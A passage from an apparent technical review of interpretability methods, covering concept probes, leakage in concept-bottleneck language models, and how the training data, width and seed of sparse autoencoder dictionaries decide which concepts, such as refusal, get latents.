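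Some researchers recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is difficult even for scene classifiers, because few large datasets have concept labels. It would be much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

### Accurate detectors that point in different directions

The TCAV results are the most surprising, because both datasets produced good detectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one detector on each dataset for each of 32 fairly common concepts. The average area under the ROC curve was 92% for the ADE20k detectors and 88% for the Pascal detectors, where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock", the detectors scored 93% and 83%, and the similarity was −0.02. Two random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional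 activation space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired directions were only slightly more alike than chance.

A detector only has to separate the images it is trained on, and the best direction for that depends on what else varies in them. Suppose the network represents rocks by adding 1 to each of two numbers, so that the concept's direction is (1, 1). In one dataset, snow makes the second number vary with a variance of 1, while the first has a variance of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the best linear detector weights each number by the concept's effect divided by the variance, which gives (100, 1). In another dataset, water makes the first number vary and the variances are reversed, so the best detector is (1, 100). The cosine similarity between the two detectors is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. Both are almost perfect, because each relies mostly on a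 number that changes by ten standard deviations when rocks are present.

Using either direction to study the network could give the wrong answer. Suppose the output for "mountain" falls by 0.5 for each unit of the first number and rises by 1 for each unit of the second. Adding a rock raises the output by 0.5. A step along (1, 100) also raises it, but a step along (100, 1) lowers it. A researcher using TCAV with the first dataset would therefore conclude that rocks lower the output for "mountain".

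Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the two datasets' images caused the mismatch. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room, so a Pascal detector for "bed" could partly be detecting sleeping people and animals. They compared the directions but not the resulting TCAV scores, so it is unclear how often a conclusion about a class would change. They also tested these methods on only one scene classifier, so it is hard to estimate the size of the effect in other models.

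### Hard concepts and long lists

An explanation such as "bathroom, because there is a toilet" suggests that the network recognizes bathrooms by detecting toilets, which is less plausible if toilets are harder to detect than bathrooms. To compare how hard concepts and classes are to detect, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear detectors for the Broden concepts on features from a standard image network and measured their average precision, adjusted so that scores for common and rare concepts were comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird data, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

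The explanations for ten randomly chosen scenes each used at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

The comparison favours the classes, though, because the classifier learned its scenes through full training on a dataset made for that purpose, whereas the concept detectors were linear, used fixed features, and in some cases had barely more than ten positive examples. Switching to features from a scene classifier made no significant difference, but different features would not fix a shortage of examples. The results are a good reason to doubt an explanation built on "screen door", but they don't show that the network doesn't use screen doors.

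A longer list covers more of what a network might represent, but people struggle to use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 online participants photographs and asked them to mark which concepts were present and to guess which of four classes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts, participants recognized 71.7% of the concepts present and took 17 seconds per image. With 32, they recognized 56.8% and took 46 seconds. Their marks determined a score for each class, and the highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction about 64% of the time, regardless of the list's length. Participants who saw only example images for each class guessed correctly 60% of the time, in 12 seconds.

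The researchers chose images for which marking the concepts correctly would always give the right class, so the errors came from people misjudging the concepts. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Still, Network Dissection uses all 1,197 Broden concepts, far more than anyone could check by hand for each image.

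### Leakage

A bottleneck model can be accurate with a short list of concepts, but its concept scores may contain more information than their names suggest. This problem is called leakage.

Suppose the list has one entry, "striped", and the model must classify tigers and zebras, which are equally common. If both animals get a score of 0.95, the last layer can't separate them, and the average class loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If zebras get 0.95 and tigers 0.70, both still count as striped, so the concept detector looks perfect, but the last layer can separate the animals by the exact score. The class loss falls almost to zero. The concept loss for tigers rises from 0.05 to 0.36, which adds 0.15 when averaged over both animals. If training gives the two losses equal weight, leaking class information through the score lowers the total loss by more than 0.5.

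The explanation for a tiger would then be "striped", which is true of both animals and so does not explain the choice. Barbiero and colleagues require that fixing the concepts also fixes the output. That requirement fails here, because a person would give both animals the same concept label but the model's output differs. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the last layer would expose the leak, because accuracy would drop to 50%.

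Changing a concept's score and observing the effect does not reveal whether the score carries information that its name leaves out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. The score's calculated contribution to the output is correct, and changing the score will confirm it, but the name "sports" leaves out the information about gender.

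To measure the problem, Madsen and colleagues also trained small language models with a built-in layer of concepts, and some of the time replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels. This limits how far training the model to predict text can distort the scores. In one run, the replacement rate fell from 100% to 50% and stayed there. In the other, it fell to zero. The two models did equally well at predicting text and on two standard benchmarks. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept made more likely. The average rating was about 3.7 in the first run and 2.6 in the second.

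This difference would not have shown up in the usual performance figures. The rating is only an indirect sign of leakage, because it is based on each concept's fixed effect on the output and not on the information hidden in the concept's score. When the researchers later reduced replacement to zero near the end of training a much larger model, the rating stayed at about 3.8. The damage may therefore depend on how early a model starts relying on its own scores.

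### Making room for unlisted concepts

A short concept list encourages leakage because it omits information that the task requires. The main remedy is to represent that information separately. Interpretable basis decomposition, a 2018 method for image classifiers, expresses each prediction as a combination of listed concepts and a leftover vector. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added an unlabelled channel to bottleneck models that generate data, and trained the channel to be orthogonal to the labelled concepts.

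Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea on a much larger scale. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits each activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unknown concepts, and e is the residual. The output layer is linear, so the score for every candidate word splits exactly into the same three parts. Because e is whatever k and u leave over, the split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, so its exactness is not evidence of a good explanation.

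Madsen and colleagues found no existing list broad enough for the known concepts, so they had a language model write tags for 44 million passages and merged 14 million distinct tags into the final list. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well each name fitted a set of characteristic words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. These ratings are good evidence that people understand the names, but they don't test whether the list is complete.

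The model learns the known concepts from labels on each passage. The unknown part learns to reproduce what remains of the activation after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts, and a penalty discourages linear overlap between the two parts. This measure of overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 after instruction training, which means the two parts were less cleanly separated.

Madsen and colleagues take the absolute size of each part's contribution to a word's score and calculate the combined share from known concepts (k) and unknown concepts (u). This share was 85% after the main training run, 88% after a second phase and 89% after instruction training. The measure doesn't give a separate share for the unknown concepts, and it would be just as high if they made nearly all of the combined contribution.

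A smaller experiment suggests that Steerling's unknown (unlabelled) concepts matter a good deal. Steerling compresses the directions of these concepts to save memory. Without the compression, the combined share in a small test model was about 90% instead of 80%, although the list of known concepts was the same. More capacity for unknown concepts can therefore make a model look more interpretable by this measure without adding any named concepts.

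Calculating shares from absolute sizes can also understate the residual's importance. If the known concepts contribute 5 to a word's score, the unknown concepts −4 and the residual 1, the known and unknown concepts together have a 90% share. But the score is 2, and removing the residual would halve it.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's release announcement, reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training a small model without a residual from the start hurt performance much more. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model that had one. The residual may be needed mainly during training, though the two tests also differ in model size.

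Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unknown concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. A list of tags for a passage's topic, purpose and tone could easily omit these. Most unknown concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own directions, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones, but a language model rated both groups about equally clear.

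The unknown concepts still need names before anyone can use them in an explanation. Each word of output can involve up to 128 of them, plus up to 32 known concepts, which is far more than most participants in the human study wanted to deal with. Guide Labs names a concept by looking at the words that the concept makes most likely. This works well for British spelling, but it is unlikely to produce a clear name for a concept that slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated words.

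## Experiments that change the dictionary's training data or source model

Researchers choose the training text for a learned dictionary and the model that supplies the activations, though they don't choose the individual entries. If the allocation argument is right, a concept that is rare in that text will probably get no latent of its own. To test this, researchers can train two dictionaries that differ only in their training text, then check whether each has a latent for a concept that is common in one text and rare in the other.

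### Refusal in two dictionaries

Refusal of harmful requests suits this test well because web pages often mention bombs but rarely contain a request for an assistant to help build one. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which Kissane and colleagues made the comparison on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on activations from the same middle layer, one using the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, and all other settings were identical. They also wrapped the Pile text in the model's chat format so that the training data for both SAEs would include the control tokens that mark the start and end of a message.

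Refusal also has the advantage that researchers can locate it without a dictionary. Arditi and colleagues had found a direction in several models whose removal stops them from refusing. To compute it, one averages the activations at the last token of many harmful instructions and subtracts the same average for harmless ones:

r = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless)

To find out how much of r a dictionary captures, the researchers replaced every activation with its reconstruction and took the difference again. Since x̂ = Dz + c, the constant c cancels, which leaves

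r̂ = D · [mean(z | harmful) − mean(z | harmless)]

The rebuilt direction r̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the latents' directions. Each latent's weight is how much more strongly it fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, so a latent that fires equally on both contributes nothing.

The chat-trained SAE's version of r̂ was closer to r and needed far fewer latents. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by the size of their weights, kept the top few, and used linear regression to find the combination that best matched r. The web-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat-trained one.

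The top three latents in each ranking suggest why. Their descriptions come from a quick look at the text that activated each one most strongly.

| Rank | Chat-trained SAE | Web-trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of a harmful request | Control tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| 2 | End of a harmful request, often a sexual one | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| 3 | End of a harmless request (negative weight) | End of a harmless request (negative weight) |

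Someone using the web-trained dictionary to explain a refusal would therefore get an explanation in terms of line breaks and chemistry. The web-trained latent whose direction was closest to r fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". That concept is broader than a harmful request, since a news report would also activate the latent.

The usual quality scores gave little warning of this. On chat text, the two SAEs compared as follows.

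| Measure | Chat-trained SAE | Web-trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average active latents (L0) | 57 | 75 |
| Variance explained | 81.16% | 75.42% |
| Loss recovered | 96.18% | 95.07% |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.390 | 0.502 |

Loss recovered looks almost equal for the two SAEs because it measures the loss added by using reconstructions relative to the loss added by setting the activations to zero, which the figures imply is about 10.2. The web-trained SAE raises the loss by 0.112 more than the other does. That is a 29% larger increase, but it changes loss recovered by only one percentage point. The gap in variance explained is easier to see, but it doesn't show that refusal is among the things missing.

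To test whether the text or the model mattered more, the researchers trained another pair of SAEs on the base model, before chat training, and used them to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text did better than one trained on the chat model with web text. Perhaps the base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and chat training mostly teaches it how to respond. If so, a dictionary can learn the distinction from either model, provided its training data contains enough requests. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also beat the web-trained SAE.

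This experiment is clean but small. It used one model with half a billion parameters and only one SAE per dataset, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary with the random seed or the sparsity penalty. It also used standard ReLU SAEs, and a much wider web-trained dictionary might have captured refusal after all.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.917. But the direction for incomplete requests, which lack the information the model needs to answer, had a similarity of only 0.127 with a general safety direction and −0.062 with the direction for wrongly refusing harmless requests. Some of these differences may come from the prompts,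 since subtracting averages also picks up their topic and wording. Still, a dictionary that reconstructs the direction for harmful requests could easily lack a latent for asking the user to supply a missing detail.

Joad and colleagues searched existing dictionaries, including Gemma Scope, for latents that fire more often on prompts calling for refusal. They found a small core shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of more specific latents. Specific latents are the ones a dictionary trained on general text is most likely to lack, and any kind of refusal without a latent in the dictionaries they searched could not appear in the tail.

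### Dictionaries for one subject or language

If web-trained dictionaries miss what is rare on the web, one remedy is to train a dictionary on text about the subject of interest. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B from about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance on this text than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and did less damage to the models' predictions.

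The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. The researchers' examples from Gemma Scope on the same material include latents for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get". These are only illustrations, and there are exceptions on both sides. One latent in the medical SAEs fires on the letters "lapse" in "prolapse", and one Gemma Scope latent is about medical images.

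Some of the improvement may have little to do with medicine. About 183,000 of the examples come from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, all in the same layout, so a dictionary trained on them can do without latents that a general one needs for other kinds of text. O'Neill and colleagues chose the uniform layout partly for this reason. They conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every concept a subject requires, but a higher score on exam questions can't establish that, because doctors' notes or patients' questions might involve concepts that never come up in an exam.

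Their training run was also short, at 49 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder needs much less training data to score well on reconstruction and similar metrics than to learn reproducible latents. A second run on the same medical text might therefore produce noticeably different latents with equally good reconstruction.

Researchers can add to a general dictionary instead of replacing it. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept the original SAE fixed and trained a second, smaller SAE to predict its reconstruction error on specialized text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. They first trained a general SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B activations from educational web pages, then trained a separate set of 1,024 extra latents for each of three kinds of text.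 The table gives the fraction of variance explained.

| Test text | General SAE | With extra latents for that text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

The original SAE scored 0.719 on general web text, and its score fell by more than a third on Russian text. The extra latents recovered the whole loss, with only about five more active per token. Any extra latents would help a little, but five per token seem unlikely to explain so large a rise unless the original dictionary was missing something that the model often represents in Russian text.

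The size of the gap depends heavily on the dictionary and the model. A published SAE for Llama-3.1-8B explained 0.657 of the variance on Russian text, and extra latents raised that only to 0.713. When Koriagin and colleagues retrained all of the Qwen SAE's latents on the debates, its score there rose to 0.850, but its score on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515. The number of latents was fixed, so the new concepts displaced old ones.

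These comparisons all require training a new SAE. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, offers a check that takes less compute, based on how the sparsity penalty affects nested concepts. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and an input contains both at strength 1. Using a separate latent for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ. Training therefore moves the labrador latent to the combined direction, and the dog latent stops firing on labradors. This is feature absorption again, so in a fully trained dictionary no latent should fire only when another one does.

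If such nested pairs appear when someone applies the dictionary to new text, training on that text would have produced a different dictionary. Dorrell tested a GPT-2 Small SAE trained on English web text. Among 14 million pairs of latents, none were nested in this way on English web text or English Wikipedia, but some were on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

The failures show that a latent's name can be accurate for one kind of text and wrong for another. One latent stands for French loanwords in English text, but on French Wikipedia it fires widely, including whenever a latent for "as" or "like" fires. Another fires on islands and beaches in web text and on nested indentation in code. An automatic explanation of a program that used names taken from web text would label the nested indentation as islands and beaches.

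The check is limited because it assumes a penalty on the total strength of the latents. In Peng and colleagues' theory, which instead limits the number of active latents, a large dictionary can keep a general concept apart from its subtypes. Passing the check is also weak evidence of a good fit, because the rule is necessary but not sufficient. A dictionary can pass on English Wikipedia and still lack many of its topics.

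A dictionary depends on how its training text is prepared as well as on the text's subject. The standard method joins unrelated texts into blocks of equal length, so a chat model processes one conversation with pieces of another in its context. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead fed the texts to instruction-tuned models one at a time, and the reconstruction error on a logarithmic scale fell from 5.20 to 0.65. A difference between a published dictionary and a new specialized one may therefore come partly from how the text was prepared, rather than entirely from the concepts in it.

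### Letting the model write the text

Any outside collection may contain text unlike anything the model learned from. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training TopK SAEs on text that each model generated itself. They prompted the model with only its start-of-text token and usually generated about 100 million tokens.

The main test was whether two SAEs with different random seeds learned the same latents. Latents were paired one to one, and a pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity of its directions was at least 0.7. On Pythia-2.8B, 29% of latents were shared when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 22% for two collections of instructions and answers and 13% for a third, FLAN. Pythia had no instruction training, so the instruction data should be fairly foreign to it. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the share was 71% for the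 model's own text and for the other two instruction collections, and 61% for FLAN, so the advantage of the model's own text was mostly over FLAN.

The method had no advantage in stability over web text. In all five other models, the model's own text gave a lower share than the Pile, and in four of them it also gave a lower share than FineWeb, another web collection. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three kinds of text gave about 10%. Cho and colleagues suggest that web collections are already varied enough to cover what these models learned.

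Stability is an indirect measure of what a dictionary leaves out, because two dictionaries can agree perfectly and both lack the same concept. A model's own writing also has gaps, since it reflects what the model tends to produce without a prompt, which may be a small part of what it can handle. In the text generated by Gemma 2B, only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary appeared as the first token. A chat model writing without a prompt might seldom produce a harmful request followed by a refusal, but Cho and colleagues did not test instruction-tuned models.

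They also measured fake features, which they define as latents that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens. They treat these latents as artefacts because random tokens contain no real content. The share of fake features was lower with the model's own text than with either web collection in five of seven models.

The differences are very small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 0.42% for the model's own text, 0.53% for the Pile and 0.55% for FineWeb. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, those shares equal about 68, 88 and 90 latents.

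It is also doubtful that these latents are fake. A model may well represent how predictable a text is, and a latent for unpredictability would correctly fire constantly on random tokens. A latent specific to the layout of one exam, however, would not fire on random tokens and so would count as genuine. Cho and colleagues did not examine what the latents they called fake respond to.

The accuracy of simple classifiers on the reconstructed activations may be a more useful comparison. Accuracy was higher with the model's own text than with either web collection in 12 of 18 cases, but in 11 of those 12 the lead over the better collection was less than one percentage point.

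### Moving a dictionary to another model

The refusal study suggests that a base model's dictionary can work for a chat model if the dictionary is trained on the right text. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of transfer at six depths in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. The researchers trained one set of SAEs on the base model and another on the instruction-tuned version with identical settings, then inserted both into the tuned model.

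At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two sets gave almost the same results. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE damaged the predictions more, and the difference was much larger while the model was responding to instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base dictionary fails to capture directions at that layer that matter for following instructions.

The agreement at the other layers is weaker evidence than the failure at layer 27. Wang and colleagues trained their Dream SAEs on text from the Common Pile, an openly licensed collection, so even the SAE from the tuned model had no special exposure to chat. If both dictionaries lack a latent for a habit that appears only in conversation, they will score equally well and neither will reveal it.

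The study's measure of variance explained is also lenient, because it divides the error by the average squared length of the activation instead of by its variance. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1. A dictionary that returns this average for every input would then score 90%. Changes in prediction loss are also hard to interpret, because inserting an SAE into the early layers sometimes improved Dream's predictions. A small change in prediction loss can therefore combine the effect of lost information with an unrelated benefit.

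*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) uses one dictionary for four models from different families, each with one to two billion parameters. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the method first finds stretches of text that line up in all four. A separate encoder for each model turns that model's activation into strengths for the same 32,768 latents. The method scales these strengths so that no model dominates, adds them up, and selects the 128 latents with the highest totals for all four models. Each model's decoder must then rebuild that model's activation, both from the model's own strengths and from those of each of the other models.

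In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents by itself, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model. The models share the numbering of the latents and, ideally, their meaning, but each model has its own direction for every latent. The whole system has as many parameters as four ordinary SAEs.

On average, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance when each model selected its own latents, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Selecting independently, all four models agreed on about 59 of the 128 latents for a given piece of text. This high agreement among 32,768 candidates supports the view that different models have many concepts in common. However, the training objective also rewards agreement. When latents are selected jointly, a concept that only one model has must compete for a place with concepts that get support from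 all four.

Ognev and colleagues then added new models to the finished dictionary. They kept the existing latents and their descriptions fixed and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. In part of this training, the new model used the latents that the original models selected. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model whose base version was among the original four, the dictionary explained 1.006 times as much variance as an SAE trained specifically for that model. On this measure, the old dictionary seems able to express whatever instruction training added.

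### Whether an equal score rules out a missing concept

The ratio of 1.006 would be about the same if the dictionary had missed refusal completely. Ognev and colleagues trained and tested on English educational web pages, where an instruction-tuned model rarely has reason to refuse, apologize or ask what the user meant. The special SAE in the comparison was trained on the same kind of text, so it probably lacks those concepts as well.

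Even a concept that occurs in the test text can have too small an effect on the score to notice. If it accounts for 0.1% of the variance, a dictionary without it might score 0.799 instead of 0.800. Three training runs of the shared dictionary differed by up to 0.003 in the variance explained for each model, so nobody could distinguish this loss from variation between runs. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens, and that one instruction-tuned model can't settle the general question. Their main findings about agreement between models held up on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia text is also unlikely to contain many refusals.

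Attaching a new model could hide a new concept in another way. The new model learns its own directions, so an old latent can keep its description while gaining a direction that partly represents a concept the original models lacked. For a typical latent, the strengths in the attached Llama model had a correlation of 0.786 with those in the original models. This makes it unlikely that most latents changed their meaning, but it is weak evidence about rare latents, where a new concept would most easily fit.

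A stronger test would repeat the refusal experiment on the attached model, computing the refusal direction from its activations on harmful and harmless requests and checking how well the old latents rebuild it. The refusal study could identify a missing concept because it had this independent target and because the chat-trained SAE showed that a dictionary of the same size could learn the concept from the activations. If a concept is rare in both collections, both dictionaries will miss it and their scores will agree, so comparing them will not reveal the omission.

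Changing the training text can also replace one gap in the dictionary with another. On web text, the chat-trained SAE from the refusal study explained 74.15% of the variance and the web-trained one 80.81%, nearly the reverse of their scores on chat. Switching to the chat-trained dictionary would add a latent for harmful requests but lose some of what the web-trained dictionary expressed about ordinary web pages, and the two percentages don't show which concepts were lost.

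## Experiments that change the dictionary's size or random seed

A dictionary with a fixed number of latents can often gain one set of concepts only by losing another. Wider dictionaries have room for both, and they do contain concepts that narrower ones lack. But as the width grows, concepts from the narrower dictionary can split, merge or stop covering some of their cases. Retraining with a different random seed also changes which concepts the dictionary contains, even when the text and width stay the same.

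### Coverage and width

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in this dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Scaling Monosemanticity searched for each concept by running a prompt that named it and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description picked out that concept specifically. This procedure would miss a borough's latent if it ranked sixth. The reconstruction may also represent a borough that has no latent of its own, just as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York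 City. The 60% is therefore the share of boroughs for which the search found a dedicated latent, and the dictionary may express more of them.

Whether a concept had a latent depended strongly on how often it appeared in the text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 one-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would thus need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

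Live latents are the ones that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The wider dictionaries had many dead ones.

| Total latents | Dead | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | about 1 in 12 million |

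A 32-fold increase in width produced only about 11 times as many live latents. Some of the latents counted as dead may work but represent rare concepts, because a latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in the sample.

Under this relation, a concept 200 times rarer would need 200 times as many live latents, whereas in the theory section's simulation it needed a dictionary only about 34 times as wide. The relation follows from the allocation argument if a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a common pattern in word counts.

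The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude's training text, so these results can't show whether a rare element lacks a latent because the model hardly represents it or because it appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text. The model listed the boroughs correctly, which makes the second explanation more likely for them.

### Splitting and composition

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary split concepts that the smaller one already had. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Splitting can also reveal distinctions nobody was looking for. In an example that Leask and colleagues cite, a base64 latent splits into three more specific ones, one of which fires on strings that encode ordinary text. Few people would have put that on a list of concepts.

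Composition, by contrast, joins concepts that vary independently, as in the dictionary with nine latents for coloured shapes. In that case, joining them reduced the sparsity penalty. In a TopK SAE, which has a fixed number of active latents, using one latent instead of two lets another latent be active. If an input contains eight coloured shapes and the limit is 32, combined latents take up 8 of the 32 instead of 16, leaving 24 to represent the rest of the activation. The nine-latent dictionary can therefore get a lower reconstruction error even though it contains no more information about colours and shapes.

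The nine-latent dictionary would give the same reconstruction whether the model memorizes combinations or represents colour and shape separately. Someone who sees "blue square" and "blue circle" in that dictionary might still conclude that the model memorizes combinations.

### Absorption

The first letter of a word is a useful test concept because nobody can dispute the right answer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, but no dictionary's latents did as well as the probes.

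One latent in a 16,384-latent dictionary seems to detect words beginning with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with s" direction to the reconstruction.

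To check that the model uses the first-letter information in the "short" latent, Chanin and colleagues set that latent to zero. This changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the first-letter probe. Someone relying on the latents' names would wrongly conclude that the model recognized the word "short" but did not register its first letter.

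In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the cause is a sparsity penalty acting on nested concepts, as in the dog and labrador example. They made activations from four concepts with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the concepts occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one concept occurred only with a more common one, its latent pointed along the sum of the two directions, and the common concept's latent stopped firing when both were present.

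Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some that they trained on two other models. Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts a case only if all of a letter's main latents are inactive and a single other latent has by far the largest effect, so it misses cases in which the effect is spread across several latents. The measure also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt.

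Allowing more active latents does not solve the problem. In the sparsest dictionaries, letter latents usually fired correctly but missed many words, while in the densest they fired on too many words.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary may represent information the narrower one lacks, while others may only redescribe information it already captures. Leask and colleagues separated the two kinds by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They used their eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the smallest of which has 768 latents and each of the rest twice as many as the one before.

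"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares each latent in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the most similar direction in a smaller one. It calls the latent novel if their cosine similarity is below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. When latents were added to the smaller SAE one at a time, novel latents tended to lower the reconstruction error, while reconstruction latents tended to raise it because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already contained.

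To avoid double counting, they linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped whole linked groups, removing the old latents as they inserted the new ones. Adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups turns the smaller SAE into the larger one. The additions raise the number of active latents, and the swaps lower it on average because the larger SAE describes the same information with fewer.

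The SAE with 768 latents had an error of 2.72, and the one with 1,536 had an error of 2.22. Adding only the larger SAE's novel latents to the smaller one lowered its error by almost 10%, closing about half the gap. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher where this latent fires than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

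The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Splitting alone would not show this, since the smaller dictionary already contained the concept that was split. The number of novel latents is less certain, because it depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by looking at the data. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they had to use a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained the second SAE described earlier, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 meta-latents and described each latent with about four of them on average. Besides science, fame and Germany, the meta-latents for the Einstein latent represented astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Those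 for the Android latent represented mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

Two findings are evidence that latents are not atomic. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

The result is weaker as evidence about the model itself. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what makes the Einstein latent distinctive may lie outside its listed parts. Absorption would also put "scientist" into the Einstein latent's direction even if the model represented "Einstein" and "scientist" separately. A mixed latent therefore doesn't rule out atomic concepts in the network, because the SAE may simply have failed to separate them.

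### Matryoshka SAEs

One remedy for splitting and absorption is to train several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require the early ones to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is

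loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

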